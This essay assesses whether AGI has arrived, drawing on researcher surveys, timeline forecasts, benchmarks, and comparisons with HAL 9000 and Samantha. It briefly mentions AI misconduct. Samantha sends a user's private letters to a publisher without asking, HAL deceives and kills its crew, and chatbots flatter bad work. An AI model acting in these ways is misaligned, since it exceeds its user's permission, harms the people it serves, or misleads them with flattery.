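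The objection that language models lack agency is more relevant to social competence. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as answering accurately but only when asked, and say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

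A system that only answers questions may well count as intelligent, but it would make a poor friend or colleague, because much of social competence consists of noticing what nobody has asked about. When models in simulated teams failed to take the initiative, they had usually not noticed the problem. The harness, meaning the software that runs the model, can partly address this by prompting the model to look around at regular intervals, but the model still has to judge what deserves attention.

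On embodiment, Chen and colleagues argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Conner finds the comparison with Hawking unfair because Hawking had a body and acted in the world with technical help. Conner takes the serious version of the objection to be that intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which needn't involve a human body. A model that runs code and reads the error messages gets some feedback of this kind. Daniel Story, another commenter, sees an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument, which defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do but dismisses the physical ones as an anthropocentric requirement. Whether AGI requires a body depends on which tasks count as cognitive, since helping to cook a dinner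 requires one but discussing a cancelled dinner by text does not.

Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that models need far more data than children. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good answer if the question is how well a system performs today. But a new colleague who needed ten years to learn the job would be of little use, so the answer is weaker for tasks the system wasn't prepared for, where the speed of learning is part of the skill.

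*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the *Nature* comment, objects more to the question than to the comment's answer. It argues that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. The comment's evidence illustrates this. Olympiad medals and results on doctoral-level problems are strong evidence about reasoning on problems with definite answers, but the evidence about dealing with people comes largely from short conversations with strangers.

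## What researchers and forecasters expect

Doubts like LeCun's were common among AI researchers in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI systems would produce AGI.

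Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Few of them are likely to have trained the largest models. Respondents also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other systems with bodies. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76 per cent is a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in the subject.

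### What "scaling up" left open

Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, describes the question as whether "scaling up" current approaches could lead to AGI, a general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* treats it more narrowly, as a question about adding computing power and data to current models.

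The same researcher can give opposite answers under the two readings. Suppose one researcher thinks that gains from bigger pretraining runs will stall but that reinforcement learning, tools and good memory will provide the remaining progress. Another thinks neural networks are the wrong basis for intelligence. On the narrow reading, both would answer "unlikely", although the first expects current techniques to succeed. Confusion was more likely because the panel worked on its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing.

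Other answers suggest that many respondents had deeper doubts. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, that is, based on explicit rules and logic. Even this is hard to compare with later developments, because language models now often work with symbolic programs such as the proof checker Lean, and nobody could say what percentage of the combined system is symbolic.

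The Decoder reports that the panel also listed more specific weaknesses, including long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular events, and understanding cause and effect. The AI-run café in Stockholm had trouble with several of these more than a year later. Headlines went further than the survey. Landymore's called scaling a "dead end", and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* made a similar claim, but a researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still think it contributes something.

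### A later panel

The closest thing to a successor is LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In April and May 2026, panel members forecast when AGI would arrive. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such forecasts, reports that they defined AGI as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median answer was 2050.

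The panel estimated a date and did not judge a method, so its answers neither confirm nor contradict the 2025 result. Someone who answered 2050 might expect current techniques to succeed slowly, or a new one to arrive in 2045. The answers also predate most of the year's surprises. That spring, the leading models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the AAAI survey, 70 per cent had opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. The questions and samples differ, so the apparent change may not be real. People can also want to slow AI because of the harm it does now, without expecting AGI.

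### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts shows how much a definition can affect a forecast. The survey described human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant AI that could accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

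Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task could presumably take over every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. People may picture a list of exercises when asked about "every task" and a nurse or a plumber when asked about "every occupation". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers into a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, and recommends reporting that range instead of a single year.

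### Positions in late 2026

Two founders of DeepMind seem to agree that AGI is close. Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent.

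Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, which means 2028 or 2029 if counted from October 2026. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, although other reports give different figures. He defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg's estimates would put in the early 2030s unless he has since shortened the interval. Hassabis and Legg therefore disagree more than their similar dates suggest, because the dates refer to different achievements.

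Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how fast AI advanced in mathematics, and he argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want theories and understanding as well as answers, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which it can find out by running the experiment.

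Patel does not think today's models already have general competence. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeats his long-held view that they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a similar position in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI systems do the research.

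Patel and Kokotajlo think current methods will produce AI systems that are good at AI research, and that those systems will then find whatever is missing. If they are right, something new is needed, but current methods will still lead to it. Their views therefore don't clearly fit either answer to the question AAAI put to researchers.

In the same conversation, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He doubts that AI systems could keep making rapid progress by using a fixed stock of computing power and data more efficiently. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

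Erdil gave another reason for caution in an earlier podcast comparing forecasts with Barnett. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution can't have done much to make people good at chess. Evolution has probably had a long time to refine the skills at which nearly everyone is competent, so those should be harder for machines to match. Erdil's examples were common sense and adapting a plan when circumstances change. At the time, Claude was getting stuck in a Pokémon game although it could have told a human player what to do next.

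Ordinary social skill looks like one of these abilities, since most adults could answer the friend who cancelled dinner but hardly any could prove a theorem. Erdil also argued that models were improving much more slowly at such practical skills than at mathematics. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 is evidence against this claim, because those games require exploring and changing plans, but the errors of the AI-run shops and the café support it.

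AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes two people who said in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* also gives neither for its last prediction for the coming year, which is just "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report scores its own predictions (last year two out of ten were right, five partly right and three wrong), but that nobody will be able to score this one without a definition.

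### What remains when the definitions match

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | spring 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | median 2050 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | about 2028–29 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
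| Legg | November 2026 | an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people do | over 50% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Patel sets a higher bar than the LEAP panel in everything but cost, yet his date is twenty years earlier. An AI as good as the best experts in every field would meet nearly all of the panel's conditions, so the two forecasts reflect different beliefs about the world. Events between May and November may explain part of the gap.

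One disputed question, which Erdil and Kokotajlo identify, is how much faster AI research goes when AI does the work and the supply of computing power stays the same. AI companies can measure this as they go. Another is whether skill at problems with checkable answers leads to skill at problems without them. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, as opposed to answering them. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem without that ability. His reply works for AI research if progress there comes from well-defined experiments, but experiments can't settle social questions such as how to treat a hurt friend.

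Whether AGI exists today still depends on its definition. Two people who agree on every test score in 2026 could disagree about whether it exists if only one of them requires a system to learn a job over several months.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor, mostly because they were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach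 $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Over the period he examined, forecasts would have been worse if they had relied instead on outside experts and superforecasters, who give much later dates. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* recommends doing so, making the common argument that chief executives' incentives make their statements a "weak data point". The suspicion is reasonable, since Huang, for example, sells AI chips, but an interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong. Employers don't fully explain the differences between forecasts either, because Erdil and Hassabis both work for Google DeepMind and their dates are more than ten years apart. Todd also has a stake, since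 he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he marks many of his own numbers as too low.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering to the optimists. It tracks the most prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a small and unusual sample, but the correct one was about problems with definite answers, and those two misses were about whole jobs. Experts may therefore have been too pessimistic about mathematics but not about everything. None of the five concerned tact or friendship, so they provide little evidence about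 social competence.

Opinion moved quickly in autumn 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some other experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027.

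Several of the revised forecasts depend on the same METR estimate and will have to change if it turns out to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues based their revision on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and on its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Patel also cites METR's work at Anthropic, but adds that it concerns well-defined tasks.

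## HAL 9000, Samantha and informal tests set beside the measurements

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because their definitions differ. HAL 9000 and Samantha are more familiar standards, since millions of people have seen what they can do, but the films don't define AGI either. Using a character as a standard requires listing the abilities it shows on screen and checking, for each one, whether researchers have measured anything comparable in a real system.

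### The 1997 audit of HAL

HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, it starts operating on 12 January 1997. That month the engineer David Stork published *HAL's Legacy*, a book in which specialists compared HAL with real computers. The Danny Reviews review of the book lists Murray Campbell on chess, Ray Kurzweil on speech recognition and Douglas Lenat on common sense among its contributors. Garfinkel (1997) interviewed Stork and other researchers for the *Wired* article *2001 Double Take* and estimated when computers would reach HAL's level.

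| Ability | Computers in January 1997 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue could beat all but about a dozen people | nearly there |
| Recognising speech | 60,000 words, with a pause after each | by 2001 |
| Speaking | good with set phrases, otherwise mechanical | about 5 years |
| Lip-reading | early research | the gist within 10 years |
| Vision | a separate program for each of HAL's tasks | no date |
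| Language and common sense | nobody knew how | 10 to 30 years |

Chess came first, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Common sense took much longer than Lenat hoped. His company's program, Cyc, held more than two million hand-entered pieces of knowledge, such as "Once you are dead, you stay dead", and he thought that by 2001 it would be making surprising discoveries as a member of a research team. In a talk on the film, Stork judged that reality had overtaken it in chess, hardware and graphics but had fallen far short in speech, language, vision, lip-reading, planning and common sense. According to Wurth, in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Stork told the *News-Gazette* that the film's makers had been optimistic or the field was harder than people thought.

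The estimate of 10 to 30 years for language and common sense has held up best, since it meant between 2007 and 2027. But the progress came from training networks on text rather than from typing in facts. Garfinkel also expected every other ability to follow once machines understood language, which has only partly happened.

### HAL's abilities in 2026

Specialised programs have far surpassed HAL's chess, which on screen is limited to a win against an astronaut, Frank Poole. A language model can now call such a program as a tool, but the moves would then not be evidence of the model's own reasoning.

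Continuous speech recognition, which companies would not demonstrate to Garfinkel in 1997, is now standard on phones. Whether machines can speak as well as HAL is harder to judge. HAL's voice belonged to an actor, Douglas Rain, who was told to sound emotionless but varied his timing and pitch because he understood what he was saying. Researchers in 1997 therefore thought that a natural voice would require a better understanding of language. Yet the speech systems that listeners heard in 2025 were nearly as coherent as people and still stressed the wrong words. But HAL doesn't have to pass for human, so a clear and pleasant synthetic voice would be enough to match it.

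HAL reads the astronauts' lips through a window and learns that they may disconnect it. Clarke thought computers would never be able to do this, but the director, Stanley Kubrick, insisted on the scene for dramatic effect. In 2016 researchers at Oxford University and Google DeepMind trained a network that lip-read BBC television clips better than a professional. That result only partly matches the scene, because HAL sees both men from the side, while people on television often face the camera.

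In one scene, HAL looks at a sketch by the astronaut Dave Bowman, recognises the sitter and says that Bowman has improved a great deal. A program at MIT could recognise faces in line drawings by 1997. Noticing improvement also requires memory of the earlier sketches and some standard of quality, and there seems to be no test of this. Researchers could collect one person's drawings over several months, have art teachers rank them, and check whether a model's ranking matched theirs. They would need to include some later drawings that were worse than earlier ones, because chatbots praise bad work too readily.

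HAL plans the ship's whole operation. The nearest measurements of this ability are mixed. GPT-6 Astra planned its way through almost every unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, but the AI manager of the Stockholm café couldn't manage its bread orders reliably. The café is the closer comparison because running a ship also means managing supplies and people for months.

The LUDIUS episodes with several residents are a fairly close counterpart to HAL's conversations with the crew. Like the robot asked about the guest towel, HAL has to keep a secret, because it knows the purpose of the mission and the two astronauts do not. HAL handles this badly and kills four of the crew, so only its behavior in the first half of the film is useful as a standard of social competence.

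### Samantha

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system he knows only as a voice. Her speech is a much harder standard to meet than HAL's. She laughs, hesitates and interrupts, and Theodore asks why she sighs when she doesn't need oxygen. Real speech systems in 2025 sounded artificial partly because they lacked audible breaths.

Samantha is also funny, and her humour depends on what Theodore has told her. Existing results cover only part of this. In one study, GPT-4 understood irony better than people did, while in another, readers of model-written Reddit threads noticed the lack of humour. Neither study tested whether a model can keep making the same person laugh.

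*Her* follows Samantha through months of one relationship. LUDIUS requires a robot to remember a single week, and the leading models did well at that, but a week of household facts is far simpler to remember than a love affair. Samantha also acts without being asked. Leading models often did the same in simulated workplaces, though less reliably when they were busy.

The measurements differ most on emotional support. Models beat people on multiple-choice questions about feelings, but in simulated teams they often failed to help an upset colleague.

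Two forecasts from the time of the film *Her* disagreed sharply about when an AI like Samantha would exist. In his review of the film, Kurzweil predicted 2029, the year he had already chosen for his bet on the Turing test (Souppouris, *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029*, February 2014). The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of mainstream AI, put her ability to talk about anything 30 to 50 years away, and her insight into what Theodore needs about 50 years away (PBS, *In Conversation With Gary Marcus on Robots and Spike Jonze's Her*).

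Marcus was too pessimistic about language, since models could discuss almost any subject within about ten years. He was right to treat social insight as a different and harder problem, and his separate forecast for it is still open, as is Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil thought some of the film's plot was unrealistic, including how quickly Samantha outgrows Theodore and her decision to leave him. He argued that by then she could have kept up the relationship with a tiny part of her capacity.

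### What a body adds

Kurzweil also thought it unrealistic that Samantha has no body, because displays and devices for touch could give her a virtual one. Theodore could then see her, but she still couldn't carry physical objects. C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Commander Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* have to do everything HAL does in conversation while walking through crowded rooms and handling things without breaking them or hurting anyone.

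People can clear a dinner table with little effort, but a robot has to work out from camera images where each glass is, whether it is full and how hard to grip it. In LUDIUS, "pick up" is a single command that the simulator carries out. The real robot arms running V-JEPA 2 failed at least a fifth of the time with unfamiliar objects, which is too often for a job like waiting tables.

The Star Trek android Data also shows how writers can misjudge which abilities will be hard for machines. He calculates perfectly and pilots a starship but struggles with jokes and small talk. Language models became fluent at small talk while robots still had trouble handling glasses.

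The verdicts below compare what a character does on screen with the closest result for a real system. "Partly" means that the system performed less well than the character or that the test resembles only part of the scene.

| Ability | Fictional example | Nearest measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | HAL beats Poole | Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, 1997 | matched |
| Lip-reading | HAL at the pod window | BBC clips, better than a professional | partly |
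| Judging a drawing | HAL on Bowman's sketches | none comparable | not measured |
| Planning | HAL runs the ship | 99.9% on unfamiliar games, but a café that loses money | partly |
| Talk with a group | HAL and the crew | 77% of household episodes with several residents | partly |
| Live speech | Samantha | judged human 7–31% of the time, real people 70–87% (2025) | partly |
| Shared humour | Samantha and Theodore | none comparable | not measured |
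| Memory of one person over months | Samantha and Theodore | one simulated week | not measured |
| Initiative | Samantha acts unasked | 92% on a quiet workday, 72% on a busy one | partly |
| Emotional support | Samantha comforts Theodore | 45% of tests with an upset colleague | partly |
| Handling objects | C-3PO, Data | 65–80% of attempts to move unfamiliar objects (2025) | partly |

### The coffee test

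Informal tests proposed by well-known people in technology are a little more exact than films. The coffee test began as a prediction that no machine would pass it. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes an interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He meant a robot that walks into an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and recognises what might be a coffee machine. According to Computerworld, Wozniak has also said that if he were young today, he would want to design that robot himself.

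The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes how Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a possible definition of AGI. The robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee and discovering what the buttons do. The test requires vision, movement and practical reasoning in an unprepared setting, but almost no social competence.

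Robots have each managed part of the test. *Salisbury PR2 Coffee Run Featured in the IEEE Spectrum Blog* (Pratkanis) reports that a Stanford robot called PR2 went on a coffee run by itself, but fetching coffee is easier than making it in a stranger's kitchen. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes they had not trained in, and later that year it showed a robot making espresso all day on one machine. The test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, with no chance to practise on that particular machine.

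### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". In a 2005 paper quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

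His sample list of 22 occupations includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. At least eight are mainly manual, so a system without a body could do 14 at most, or 64 per cent. The test combines reasoning, social competence and physical skill in one figure, so a low score wouldn't show which of these the system lacked. MIRI adds that no single person could pass the exams for every job on such a list. The standard is fairer if it covers what a system could learn to do, since one person could learn any one of many trades.

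Nobody has tested a current system on the whole list. The best attempts cover parts of it and are hard to combine. Agents failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in 2025, before the current models appeared. AI managers have hired staff and obtained permits, but then lost track of their own policies. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on the same idea, asks whether an AI can "hold down a job", which better describes those managers' difficulty, since they could do many of the tasks on a given morning but could not do the job over several months.

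### The film test

Marcus proposed a replacement for the Turing test in June 2014, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman had supposedly passed it. On WKNO FM (2014) he called Turing's version "kind of a gullibility test" and suggested that a machine should watch a television programme, such as an episode of *Breaking Bad*, and answer questions about it. The Next Web (2022) reported his prediction that AI would still be unable to do this with a film in 2029.

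The fullest wording comes from a bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* requires a system to watch a mainstream film it has never seen, without reading reviews. It must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and explain what the characters want and how that changes. It must also summarise the film without inventing anything or giving away the ending. Of the informal tests, this one comes closest to combining social understanding with reasoning, though the system never has to interact with the characters.

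Bamman, Chang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 old films for *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), one of two large measurements published that year. One question is whether a character or only the audience first sees a doctor enter the room during a declaration of love. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 61.1 per cent right when given the full video with sound. People got 82.0 per cent on a sample of ten films.

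Old films are a problem because a model may have read about them. Given only the title and year, three leading models answered about 40 per cent of the original questions correctly, whereas guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Bamman and colleagues removed 151 of the 779 questions to bring those scores down to chance. The human sample seems to have come from the full set, so the human and model headline scores are not for exactly the same questions. The human participants were members of the research team and could rewind the film. The largest limitation is that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, fast models, so the result is little evidence about the strongest ones.

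*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the memory problem by using 94 films released since 2023, and asked for written answers. In *Deadpool & Wolverine*, for example, Wade promises Logan that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, but later admits he isn't sure. Logan eventually sees the agency refuse. A question about how Logan's trust in Wade has changed requires evidence from scenes up to 83 minutes apart.

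Each question has a list of claims that a full answer should contain. A judge model marks each claim as stated, contradicted or left out. Recall, R, is the share of the essential claims that the answer states. Precision, P, is the number of listed claims it states divided by the number it either states or contradicts. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer states two of four essential claims, contradicts one and omits one, R is 0.5, P is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The best score from video with subtitles was 0.304. A model that read the screenplay instead scored 0.544 but still left out about half of the essential claims. Much of the difficulty is therefore in seeing what happens, but putting the story together is hard even when every action is written down. With the screenplay, one model scored 0.61 on characters' false beliefs and only 0.20 on what one character thinks another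 believes about a third.

It is also hard to judge AI in general from these numbers. Shaar and colleagues tested only open models, gave them one picture every five seconds, and replaced the sound with subtitles. They report no human score. Two annotators who checked a sample both accepted only 80 per cent of the listed claims as factually supported, so even a viewer who understood everything might lose marks.

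In both experiments, a transcript of the dialogue was not enough. Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1 per cent from subtitles alone, 13 points lower than with the full film. *CineSubBench* (2026) uses subtitles to test another of Marcus's requirements, writing a synopsis that takes account of spoilers. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can recognise when to laugh.

### What films get wrong as a standard

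In their films, HAL can see, talk, plan and play chess from the day it starts, and Samantha is witty within minutes, but real AI abilities have arrived decades apart and in an order that few people predicted. In 2013 MIRI listed four tests in what it considered increasing order of difficulty: a half-hour Turing test, making coffee in a strange house, earning a university degree as a robot student, and doing economically important jobs. Thirteen years later, AI systems can prove theorems that generations of professors could not, but making coffee in a strange house is still a research problem. Matching HAL at one ability is therefore weak evidence that a machine matches it at another.

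Film writers also choose whether an AI's actions succeed. Samantha sends a collection of Theodore's letters to a publisher without asking him, and he is delighted when the publisher accepts it. But Theodore's job is writing letters for clients, so the collection contains details of their private lives, and a real assistant that did this might get him fired. The same action counts as admirable initiative or a serious breach of trust depending on what happens next.

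Even a film of a robot's real, unfaked performance would be too short to establish reliability. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of all LUDIUS episodes. If its chance of passing were the same for every episode, it would pass ten random episodes in a row about one time in six, because 0.835¹⁰ is about 0.16. A director could film one of those runs, and the audience would see a household robot that made no mistakes.

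### Does the bar keep moving?

People impressed by AI often complain that critics raise the standard after each success, and the history partly supports them. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of superhuman intelligence. Hardly anyone thought so once computers had won at chess. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, noticed a similar pattern in critics of the Turing test, who complained that it had misled researchers and then asked for something even harder.

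The usual reply is that the early benchmarks were poor. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which showed that playing superb chess doesn't require general intelligence. Marcus (2017) made a similar argument about the Turing test, writing that a program can win by dodging questions or pretending ignorance. That describes Eugene Goostman well, but it fits GPT-4.5 less well, because judges usually picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human, though they rarely asked anything that required reasoning.

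This reply is more convincing when someone pointed out the weakness before a machine exploited it. Newell and colleagues warned in 1958 that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Marcus criticised the Turing test more than ten years before GPT-4.5 passed it. An objection raised only after a machine has passed deserves more suspicion, though it can still be right.

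Marcus's own standard has partly changed. The film test is essentially the same as in 2014, with added details such as laughing at the right moments. The number of tests a system must pass has risen from three out of five, which Marcus (2022) said would count as AGI, to eight out of ten in the bet with Brundage. Four of those ten require matching the most accomplished humans, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A reader commented at the time that some of these go well beyond AGI, which is a fair criticism if the standard is an ordinary adult. However, the bet leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which makes it easier.

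The bet at least sets the standard for success in advance. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, which may take months.
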